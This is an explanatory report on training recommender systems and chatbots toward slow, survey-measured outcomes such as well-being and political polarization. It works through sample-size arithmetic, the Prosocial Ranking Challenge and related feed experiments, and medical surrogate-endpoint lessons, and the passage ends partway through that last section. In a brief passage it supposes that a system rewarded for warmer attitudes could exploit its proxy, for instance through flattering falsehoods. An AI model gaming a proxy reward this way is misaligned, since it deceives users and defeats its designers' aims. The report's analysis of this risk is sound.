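# Training AI on outcomes that only slow, costly surveys can measure

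## What makes an outcome hard to train on?

Developers train AI systems by giving them some measure of how well they did. For some goals, such as well-being, learning, trust between political groups, and informed choice, the only way to get the measure that matters is to ask people weeks or months later how they are doing or what they think. Researchers in medicine and economics, and companies that run large websites, have faced versions of this problem and have mostly dealt with it by measuring something quicker instead.

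A company that runs a short-video app might want its feed to improve users' well-being. Three months after moving some users to a new version of the feed, it sends out a questionnaire. It might use the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) lists this scale as a possible measure. A chatbot company could do the same. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers of language models should offer at least one mode built for long-term well-being rather than for approval of the next reply, and suggests opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. Well-being is the *target outcome* here, meaning what the designers want to improve. A *proxy* is any quicker or cheaper measure they use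 in its place, such as minutes watched or a thumbs-up.

### What training normally runs on

A system's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses what to show, say or do. The *reward* is the number that training is designed to increase. After the system makes a choice and receives a reward, the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make choices with high rewards more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Training works best when rewards are plentiful, arrive immediately and can each be traced to a single choice.

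A video feed produces training data quickly and in large volumes. Stray and colleagues call most recommender systems "myopic" because they predict a user's immediate response to the next few items and rank the items by that prediction. The user watches or scrolls on, and within seconds the company has another data point. *KuaiFormer* (2024) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, collects 50 billion log entries a day from more than 400 million users. In experiments on a later Kuaishou system, described in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the reward was the view-through rate, which measures whether people keep watching what the feed shows them.

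Rewards for chatbots take a little more work to obtain. In the usual method, raters compare candidate answers and pick the one they prefer, and training makes similar answers more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can grade the answers. A program checked the final answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, during its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model was updated 10,400 times, using 512 graded answers each time, which comes to about 5.3 million rewards in one training run.

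### What changes when the reward is a survey

The most obvious difference is delay. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that the experiments behind a decision to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks. A company on that schedule could make six or more rounds of changes before the first three-month survey answers came in, and those answers would describe a version of the feed that had since been replaced.

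Survey data is also expensive to collect. Apps log behaviour automatically as people use them, but a survey takes up respondents' time, and they often have to be paid. Few people will answer a long questionnaire every week, so samples stay small. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) points out that even short surveys about a session or a single post produce orders of magnitude less data than behaviour logs. A quarterly questionnaire will produce even less.

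Delay, cost and small samples are a bigger problem because each survey answer sums up the effects of thousands of decisions, so the company can't tell from it which ones to repeat. For *SILC* (2026), a study of how apps deliver short videos, 100 regular TikTok users donated their viewing histories. They saw 332 videos a day on average, or about 30,000 in three months. People who volunteer for such a study may watch more than most, but even a tenth of that figure would put 3,000 choices by the feed behind each answer. If a user rates her life a 7 where she would otherwise have said 6, the company can't tell which videos contributed, or whether the change came from something else, such as a new job.

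One difficulty is *credit assignment*, which *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) defines as the problem of "determining the contributions of actions towards outcomes" and traces to a 1961 paper by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), sparse rewards make this problem worse, and so do delayed ones, because an action's influence appears weak when its reward comes long afterwards.

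A model can learn from a single reward for a long string of choices, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. It got one grade for an answer that could run to tens of thousands of words, and its developers compensated by having it answer the same question 16 times. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average of the 16, so whatever the better answers had in common became more likely. This method can't be used for well-being, since nobody can live the same three months 16 times. According to Anderson and colleagues, feedback instead tends to become sparse and noisy as the time horizon grows, and training shifts toward whatever signal is dense and available, such as engagement or perceived helpfulness.

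### Item surveys and outcome surveys

Platforms already survey their users a good deal, but mostly about things other than these outcomes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "item-level" surveys, which ask about a specific piece of content, from "user-level" surveys, which ask about a person's overall experience, attitudes or opinions.

In this report, an *item survey* is a question about one piece of content or one answer, shown to the user at or near the moment of use, such as "Is this post worth your time?" An *outcome survey* is a questionnaire about a person's state or attitudes, which researchers send out in waves weeks or months apart. Cunningham and colleagues' user-level category is somewhat wider than outcome surveys because it also includes questions like how someone would rate today's visit to YouTube. Such session surveys fall between the two types.

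An item survey avoids most of the trouble described above. The answer comes quickly and belongs to a known item, so a company can treat it much like a click. The company can also survey a random sample of users, whereas clicks and likes come disproportionately from a small, very active group. But the answer is still an immediate judgment about a single post. Someone can find each video worth the thirty seconds it took and still conclude after three months that the app has taken up too many of her evenings. A platform that ranks posts by predicted answers to "worth your time" is therefore training on a proxy for well-being, though perhaps a better one than watch time.

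### How many people a survey trial needs

To know whether the new feed helps, the company needs to estimate its *treatment effect*, which is how much the feed changes well-being compared with not having it. Comparing heavy users with light users won't measure this, because unhappiness may lead people to use the app more. The standard solution is a *randomized trial*, usually called an A/B test online, which randomly assigns users to versions. The users who get each version form an "arm" of the trial, and the estimated effect is the difference between the arms' average scores.

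Researchers usually express such effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. If well-being scores on a ten-point scale have an SD of 2 points, an effect of 0.03 SD is 0.06 points. No individual would notice a change that small in a questionnaire, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users.

Detecting it is a question of how much the averages wobble by luck. With *n* people in each arm and an SD of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of σ√(2/*n*). To be significant at the conventional 5% level, the measured difference must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar (80% "power"), the true effect δ must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

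*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

for each arm. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give this formula along with the common shortcut 16σ²/δ². For an effect of 0.03 SD it yields about 17,400 people per arm, or 34,900 in total. These are completed questionnaires. If half the participants drop out before the follow-up, the company has to start with twice as many, and if the new feed itself affects who drops out, the comparison is no longer fair.

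A baseline survey can reduce the required sample size. People differ in well-being for reasons that predate the trial, and the survey lets the analyst remove the part of the final score that the baseline score predicts. If the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.8 gives a factor of 0.36, which reduces the sample from 17,400 to about 6,300.

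That correlation is optimistic. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 0.50 across 464 such correlations from 20 health trials, with lower values at longer gaps. The averages were 0.66 and 0.67 in the two trials of older people living independently, who are probably more like app users than hospital patients are. At a correlation of 0.5, the company needs about 13,100 people per arm. Everyone also answers twice, so if both waves cost the same, a baseline survey saves money only when the correlation is above roughly 0.71.

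| True effect | People per arm, no baseline survey | Baseline correlation 0.5 | Baseline correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 1,180 | 570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 4,710 | 2,260 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 13,100 | 6,300 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 118,000 | 56,500 |

Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, because the formula divides by the square of the effect. This is why testing videos one at a time can't solve credit assignment, which means working out how much each video contributed. If an effect of 0.03 SD is spread evenly over 30,000 videos, each video contributes a millionth of an SD, and a trial that changed just one video would need about 16 trillion people in each arm.

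*Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2025) uses $10 a respondent as an illustrative price. At that price, the trial without a baseline survey costs about $350,000 and yields one noisy estimate of how much better or worse the new feed is than the old one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates. Checking that many updates one after another, each with its own three-month trial, would take 2,600 years and, even with the good baseline survey, some 130 million participants. No one would train a system that way, but the gap is too large for modest savings on surveys to close. Tests on behaviour don't have this limit. Kuaishou tested OneRec on 5% of the traffic from feeds with 400 million daily users, and could measure how long they stayed without surveying them.

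### Noise in the answers

People often answer the same question differently on different days, even when nothing in their lives has changed. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise.

Random noise doesn't change the expected raw treatment effect. If the feed adds 0.06 points to people's well-being, the errors average out within each arm and the expected difference is still 0.06 points. But noise widens the spread of the scores, and the effect in SDs is the raw effect divided by that spread. The measured standardized effect is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.75, an effect of 0.03 true SDs shows up as 0.026. With a reliability of 0.4, it shows up as 0.019, and the required sample rises from 17,400 per arm without noise to about 43,600. Published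 effect sizes usually already include this shrinkage, so a planner who starts from one should not apply it again. Fu and Green also warn that two trials with the same real effect can report quite different standardized effects just because one used a noisier questionnaire.

Noise also limits how well a baseline survey can predict a later one. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.75, the expected correlation between two waves is at most 0.75, even if nobody's well-being has changed.

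One remedy is to ask more questions. In an example from Fu and Green, a researcher with 500 respondents and one measure has $5,000 more to spend. Each extra measure costs $1,000 and each extra respondent costs $10. If the reliability is 0.75, the best purchase is one more measure and 400 more people. If it is 0.4, the best purchase is two more measures and 300 more people. Extra questions therefore help most when the questions are unreliable. The gains shrink quickly with each added question, and questions with similar wording tend to share errors, so those errors don't cancel out.

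All of this assumes that the errors are unrelated to the treatment. A chatbot that encourages people to talk about their feelings might change how they read a question about mood, and the arms could then differ in their scores without differing in well-being. Adding respondents won't fix that, because the problem is validity, or whether the questionnaire measures the right thing, and even a very reliable questionnaire can lack it.

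### Ways around the problem

Designers can try to predict the outcome from quick measures that correlate with later well-being, and reward the system for those measures. Sometimes they combine several into one forecast of the long-run effect, called a *surrogate index*. Anderson and colleagues describe a range of options for chatbots. The least demanding is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's perspective. A more demanding one is to use a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out from its first part. Either way, the system trains on a proxy, and proxies tend to become less reliable once a system is trained to raise them (Goodhart's law).

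Designers can also accept the delay, learning from partial results and shifting users between versions as answers arrive. A company that has already run survey trials can instead use its records of what its systems showed people and what those people later reported to try to estimate how a new policy would have done.

The most cautious choice is to train on quick signals and keep outcome surveys for testing the result. A company that ran one three-month trial after another could check four versions a year, which is enough to reject a bad one. Anderson and colleagues would start this way, using follow-ups for evaluation first and later for training where researchers have validated them. They respond to the objection that follow-ups are too noisy and intrusive to train on. They agree that measurement is difficult and must protect privacy, but reply that the current alternative is to optimize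 for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives over the long run, without anyone auditing the effects.

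## Can a change in an algorithm move outcomes that only surveys detect?

The example trial above assumed an effect of 0.03 SD, close to what a real trial found. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US presidential election and surveyed them over the following months. The new feeds reduced *affective polarization*, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other, by 0.027 SD.

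### How the trial worked

The researchers had no access to the platforms' ranking systems, so they had participants install a Chrome extension that intercepted posts from the platform and passed them to the researchers' server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so everyone had the same delay.

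The main sample was the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Two sevenths of participants went to the control group by chance, and one seventh to each of five ranking algorithms, or "rankers":

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that scored well on qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, according to classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
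- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed, largely with posts that a language model had marked as ideologically surprising, such as a prominent conservative backing a Democrat.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied leanings, up to 15% of a user's daily posts.

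The researchers didn't train any of these rankers on the survey results. *Challenging Stereotypes* used people's political positions from the sign-up survey to personalize some of its posts, but it received no data on whether their attitudes later changed. The designers started from theories about what reduces hostility between groups and picked classifiers to match. For *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic*, they wrote a formula that takes the bridging score and subtracts half the manipulative rhetoric score and half the toxicity score. The *Challenging Stereotypes* team set its cut-offs by reading sample posts. Three of the five rankers came from a competition judged by a panel of academics, and the organizers chose the other two. The competition drew 21 entries, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge website. The classifier scores were proxies, and the surveys tested whether feeds built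 on them changed what people reported months later.

In the three survey waves, 16,823 people answered at sign-up, 5,700 in the week before the election, and 3,739 in January 2025, just before the inauguration. The trial ran for about six months, but the rankers started on different dates between 6 September and 21 October, so they had been running for roughly three to four and a half months at the last survey.

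Before the trial, the researchers registered ten primary outcomes, including polarization, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, well-being, news knowledge and time on the platforms. They analysed the survey answers with a *difference-in-differences* model, which in its simplest form is

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before).

An election campaign can make everybody angrier at the other party, and subtracting the control group's change removes that shared shift. The full model also includes a separate baseline for each person, so lasting differences between people don't affect the estimate.

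### What changed

The polarization index combined two "feeling thermometers", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with two questions about how comfortable they are having friends from each party. Participants also answered four questions from the Neely Social Media Index, an ongoing survey of people's experiences online. They reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful there, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

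| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Neely index (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
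| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, pooled | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

Bold figures are significant at the 5% level. A lower polarization score is an improvement, while a lower Neely score means a worse reported experience.

On the thermometers alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of 40. That is less than 4% of the gap, and the result is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth.

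The pooled rankers had no significant effect on well-being. The estimate was −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019, so an effect much larger than 0.04 SD in either direction is unlikely. The rankers also had no significant effect on empathy, news knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

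The table's pooled results for time probably describe mainly the two bridging rankers, which started about a month before the others. The pooled figures match those for these two rankers alone almost to the third decimal place, even though *Diverse Approval* cut time on X by half a minute. A simple average of the five rankers gives +0.13 minutes on X, rather than the pooled +0.32. Time on the three platforms together fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level. This supports the claim that the changes did the platforms little harm, at least on desktop computers.

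### How firm is the polarization result?

The 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect runs from about 0.004 to 0.051 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The number of outcomes adds to the concern, because ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organizers said in a 2024 planning post, *Dependent Variables*, that they would correct for multiple comparisons, but the published significance levels appear to be uncorrected. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by ten, which gives 0.005. The worse Neely scores would still be significant at that level (p is about 0.002), but the polarization result would not (p is about 0.02).

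That correction is strict, and there are reasons to give polarization more weight than one outcome in ten. Four of the five rankers were built to reduce it, and all five estimates point the same way. But they aren't independent, because they share one control group. If people in that group became a little more hostile by chance, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarization.

Pooling the results shows whether informed designers can reduce polarization by changing a feed, but not which design to keep. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account, reports that the trial lacked the statistical power to tell the rankers apart. *Add News* scored −0.044 and *Diverse Approval* −0.011, each with a standard error of nearly 0.02. A training algorithm would have had very little to learn from these five scores as rewards,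 even though the trial took half a year and recruitment cost more than $400,000. That is over $100 for each completed final survey, compared with the $10 per respondent assumed earlier.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 45% removed it within a week or otherwise fell out of the sample, and 53% of the rest answered a later survey. The early losses can't have biased the comparison, since no ranker started until at least two weeks after sign-up. The later losses could have biased it, but response rates were nearly identical across the groups, and people with similar characteristics were about equally likely to answer in each. The result is therefore reasonably fair for the kind of person who keeps such an extension installed, but it's less clear that it applies to everyone else.

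In another check, the researchers dropped everyone who had used X at all before the trial, and the effect fell to 0.015 SD and was no longer statistically significant. When they dropped only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the effect stayed at 0.027 SD. The first result suggests that the effect depends on X, but the second gives little support for that, and the smaller samples are too noisy to settle the question.

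Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so participants got only part of the treatment. Less hostile users might also share less hostile posts with their friends, and journalists and politicians might change what they write if calmer posts reached more people. The argument about phones is fairly solid, but the other two are guesses about behaviour that researchers can't observe in a trial on scattered individuals. Creators could also learn to write posts that score well on the classifier without being any more constructive.

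### Why other experiments found more, or nothing

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues found a larger effect in a week in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They also used a browser extension, but only on X, with 1,256 participants in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91%. In a separate experiment, it added more of them, raising exposure by 23%.

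After seven days, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder than theirs. The two results support each other, although both confidence intervals come close to zero.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points found by Piccardi and colleagues, although the two numbers measure different things. The 2.1 points is a change in warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 points is a change in the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other. Participants in the Challenge became slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, by similar amounts, so their warmth toward the other party probably rose by less than one point.

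The stronger treatment may explain much of the difference. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. On average, 32% of the posts participants saw were political, and about a tenth of all posts were flagged, so the extension had a lot of hostile material to remove. They also asked their final questions the day after the treatment ended. Nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted or grown over four months.

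In their short surveys inside the feed, reported anger also fell by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4 when people saw fewer flagged posts. Neither change was significant in the questionnaire after the experiment, which asked about emotions over the past week. That questionnaire used a coarser scale and may have missed an effect. Still, the difference shows why a platform can't assume that better answers to quick item surveys will carry over to an outcome survey. The Challenge found no effects on its own in-feed questions, perhaps because so few people answered.

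The early version of the study by Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant changes in engagement. According to ScienceBlog, the published version found that people with calmer feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they reacted at a slightly higher rate to the posts they did see. So it isn't established that X could reduce hostility on its platform without losing some engagement.

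Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no detectable effect on polarization. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms, around the 2020 US election. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, summarizes three of them. One replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, one removed reshared posts, and one reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. Each considerably changed what people saw over three months, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Allcott and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads for six weeks and also found no detectable effect on polarization.

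These results conflict with the Challenge less than they seem to. With 23,377 participants, the like-minded sources experiment (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, but it would not have detected an effect of 0.027 SD. The researchers also found that political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so most people's feeds had far less political material to rerank than those of Piccardi and colleagues' participants.

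The treatments also differed in kind. The Meta experiments changed the sources or order of posts, which changed several things at once. The chronological feed on Facebook cut uncivil posts by 43% but raised posts from untrustworthy sources by 69% and political posts by 15%. These increases may have cancelled any benefit from less abuse. Removing reshares cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 31%, but it also cut political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about the news. The Challenge and Piccardi and colleagues instead chose posts by their content, which language models had made practical. This is probably the most important difference, though no trial has compared the two approaches on the same users.

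Another explanation is that switching an algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, but switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change users' views.

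The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and these accounts stay in the feed after the algorithm is turned off. Users had chosen their original feed, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. But if the first explanation is right, the Meta experiments could have found no effect even if the ranking had shaped people's views years before. The effect of a new policy would also depend on what its users have already experienced, which would make it harder to reuse the result of an old trial.

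Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization or well-being in either direction. If they had asked only about those two outcomes, as a company with room for only a few survey questions might, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no effect on its users' attitudes.

### When the outcomes disagree

The Challenge's *Add News* ranker scored best on polarization and worst on the Neely index. It had no significant effect on news knowledge, the outcome its designers most wanted to improve. A platform choosing a ranker from these results would need some way to weigh one survey outcome against another.

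One option is to add up the effects. If an SD of each outcome counts equally, *Add News* did more harm than good (0.044 SD gained, 0.068 lost), and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did more good than harm (0.042 gained, 0.016 lost). But an SD measures how much people's answers vary, not how much an outcome matters, so someone still has to decide how much worse an experience is acceptable for a given drop in hostility.

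A platform could instead treat one outcome as the goal and the others as limits. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* seems the best choice under that rule, since it lowered polarization and its Neely score didn't fall significantly. But its confidence interval on the Neely index runs from −0.053 to +0.021 SD, so it could have made the experience noticeably worse. A useful limit would require evidence that any harm is smaller than an agreed amount, which takes a larger sample than treating "not significant" as safe.

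A bad score can also be ambiguous. Someone who reports seeing content that was "bad for the world" may have seen a hoax or an accurate report about a war. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant, and that their rankers may have pushed out posts from accounts people valued. They also admit that they had no proper cycle of user testing. Better engineering could fix the drop if poor choices of posts caused it, but if people are uncomfortable meeting the other side at all, a designer will have to choose between showing them the other side and sparing them the discomfort.

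Averages can also hide conflicts between groups of people. The pooled effect on news knowledge was close to zero, but it was −0.147 SD among participants who weren't Democrats, and slightly positive but not significant among Democrats. The researchers tested many subgroups, so this difference may be due to chance. But a platform that trained on the average would have no reason to check for such differences.

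### Should a platform aim at political attitudes?

Ranking already affects politics. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm shifted its users' views on policy. The argument for considering such effects is that a platform that refuses to do so still has them, but doesn't know what they are. Stray and colleagues argue that the aim should be to make conflict constructive rather than to eliminate it, and they chose measures that political scientists were already using.

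One objection is that affective polarization may be the wrong target. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence linking it to support for political violence or undemocratic norms. In their own trial, polarization fell slightly but support for partisan violence didn't. If the goal is to prevent violence or the erosion of democracy, the thermometer is a doubtful proxy. Hostility can also be a reasonable response to what a party has done, and an algorithm that makes people feel warmer toward that party anyway wouldn't help them.

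Piccardi and colleagues used much the same method to make people colder toward the other party as to make them warmer, and a platform's owner could choose to do either without telling anyone. Participants in these trials agreed to have their feeds changed, but ordinary users would probably never be asked. Chenyan Jia, one of Piccardi's co-authors, told Northeastern Global News that the team reordered posts rather than removing them because of concerns about censorship. Reordering only partly addresses those concerns, because moving a post far enough down the feed has nearly the same effect as removing it.

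Rewarding a system directly for changing attitudes seems riskier than ranking posts on stated properties, such as threats and insults, and using attitude surveys only to check the result. A system rewarded for warmer feelings could use any content that produced them, including flattering falsehoods about the other party, whereas people can inspect and dispute a rule against threats. Several members of the Challenge team are now building a recommender for Bluesky, a smaller social network, that would let users choose among such feeds. Giving users the choice deals with the problem of consent, but the people who choose a calmer feed may not be those whose hostility worried the designers.

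## What has medicine learned about replacing a slow outcome with a quick one?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team waited months for its last survey and still couldn't tell which of its five rankers worked best. Medical researchers often face much longer waits, so they measure something that shows up sooner. A trial of a blood-pressure drug may record blood pressure instead of strokes, and a cancer trial may record whether tumours shrink instead of how long patients live. Researchers use these measures, called *surrogate endpoints* or surrogates, to infer a treatment's effect on the outcome they care about.

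A surrogate outcome can also make a trial smaller and a treatment's effect easier to detect. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) point out in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* that some outcomes are so rare that a trial would have to be unrealistically large, and that later treatments can obscure a drug's effect on the final outcome. According to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, how patients feel, function or survive often depends on many factors, which makes the expected effect of any one treatment smaller. By the sample-size formula in the first section, a surrogate that responds twice as strongly as the final outcome, measured in standard deviations, can cut the size of a trial by three quarters.

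### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. People with more of these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s expected that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, because of their effect on heart rhythm (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000, *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*).

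The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats prevented deaths. Enrolment began at 27 clinical centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The researchers first gave patients a drug openly and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. So a drug had already improved the surrogate, the number of extra beats, in every patient they randomised.

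The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), covers 1,498 patients in the encainide and flecainide arms, over an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. In August 1991 they stopped a third drug, moricizine, because it was also followed by excess deaths.

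Fainting, heart failure, non-fatal heart attacks and the need for a pacemaker were about equally common in patients taking the drugs and those taking placebo, so tracking these other quick measures wouldn't have warned of the deaths. The final report doesn't explain the mechanism behind the deaths.

The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets sorted failures like this by cause in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* (1996). A surrogate may be only a side effect of whatever drives the outcome, so changing it doesn't change the outcome. A disease may also cause harm in several ways, and a treatment that blocks only the one the surrogate reflects will look better than it is. Sometimes a treatment looks worse than it is because it helps in a way the surrogate doesn't measure. Finally, a treatment may affect the outcome in ways unrelated to the disease, such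 as by poisoning the patient. CAST probably belongs mainly to this last group. A video feed could fail in the same way if people enjoyed each video more but slept less.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition. A measure is a surrogate for an outcome, with respect to a particular treatment, if testing whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Write *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate, *T* for the true outcome and *f* for a probability distribution. Buyse and Molenberghs set out four criteria for checking the definition:

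1. *f*(*S* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*). The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. *f*(*T* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*T*). The treatment changes the outcome.
3. *f*(*T* | *S*) ≠ *f*(*T*). The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. *f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* | *S*). Once the surrogate's value is known, knowing who had the treatment adds nothing to the prediction.

The fourth criterion matters most. In general,

*f*(*T* | *Z*) = ∫ *f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) *f*(*S* | *Z*) d*S*.

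If criterion 4 holds, the first term inside the integral becomes *f*(*T* | *S*). If the treatment also has no effect on the surrogate, the second term becomes *f*(*S*) and the integral equals *f*(*T*), so the treatment has no effect on the outcome either.

Even when criterion 4 holds, a treatment can change the surrogate without changing the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs show this with invented data in which a surrogate has three levels, with risks of a bad outcome of 20%, 50% and 80%. Compared with the control arm, the treated arm has 200 fewer people at the middle level and 100 more at each of the other two. The surrogate has changed, but 280 of the 500 people in each arm have the bad outcome.

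A surrogate's correlation with the outcome satisfies only criterion 3. In people with AIDS, a falling count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, reliably predicted death. But in studies of AIDS drugs, changes in the count didn't account for the drugs' whole effect on patients. The problem was starker in CAST, where patients on the drugs had fewer extra heartbeats but a higher death rate. This couldn't happen if fewer extra beats meant a lower risk and the drugs affected survival in no other way.

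Criterion 4 can also fail when the surrogate carries the whole effect, because of *confounding*, in which a hidden common cause makes two measures move together. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service whose subscribers watch more, and are more likely to stay, if they have more free time. Suppose a new feature raises viewing and affects retention only through viewing. Someone who watches ten hours with the feature probably has less free time than someone who watches ten hours without it. Comparing the two makes the feature look bad for retention, because people with less free time are less likely to stay.

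The criteria are also hard to apply. Criterion 2 requires a proven effect on the slow outcome, but researchers who had that wouldn't need a surrogate. Criterion 4 requires proof that a difference is exactly zero, but a small trial can easily miss a difference that exists.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested in 1992 that researchers estimate how much of the effect a surrogate captures instead of testing whether it captures everything. If β is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and β*ₛ* is what remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the *proportion explained* is

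PE = 1 − β*ₛ*/β.

A perfect surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so its proportion explained (PE) is 1. Buyse and Molenberghs calculated PE for a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart within a year, and the surrogate was losing at least two lines within six months. Interferon was harmful. Within a year, 54% of patients on the drug had lost at least three lines, compared with 38% on placebo. The figures for the six-month surrogate were almost the same, 54% and 37%.

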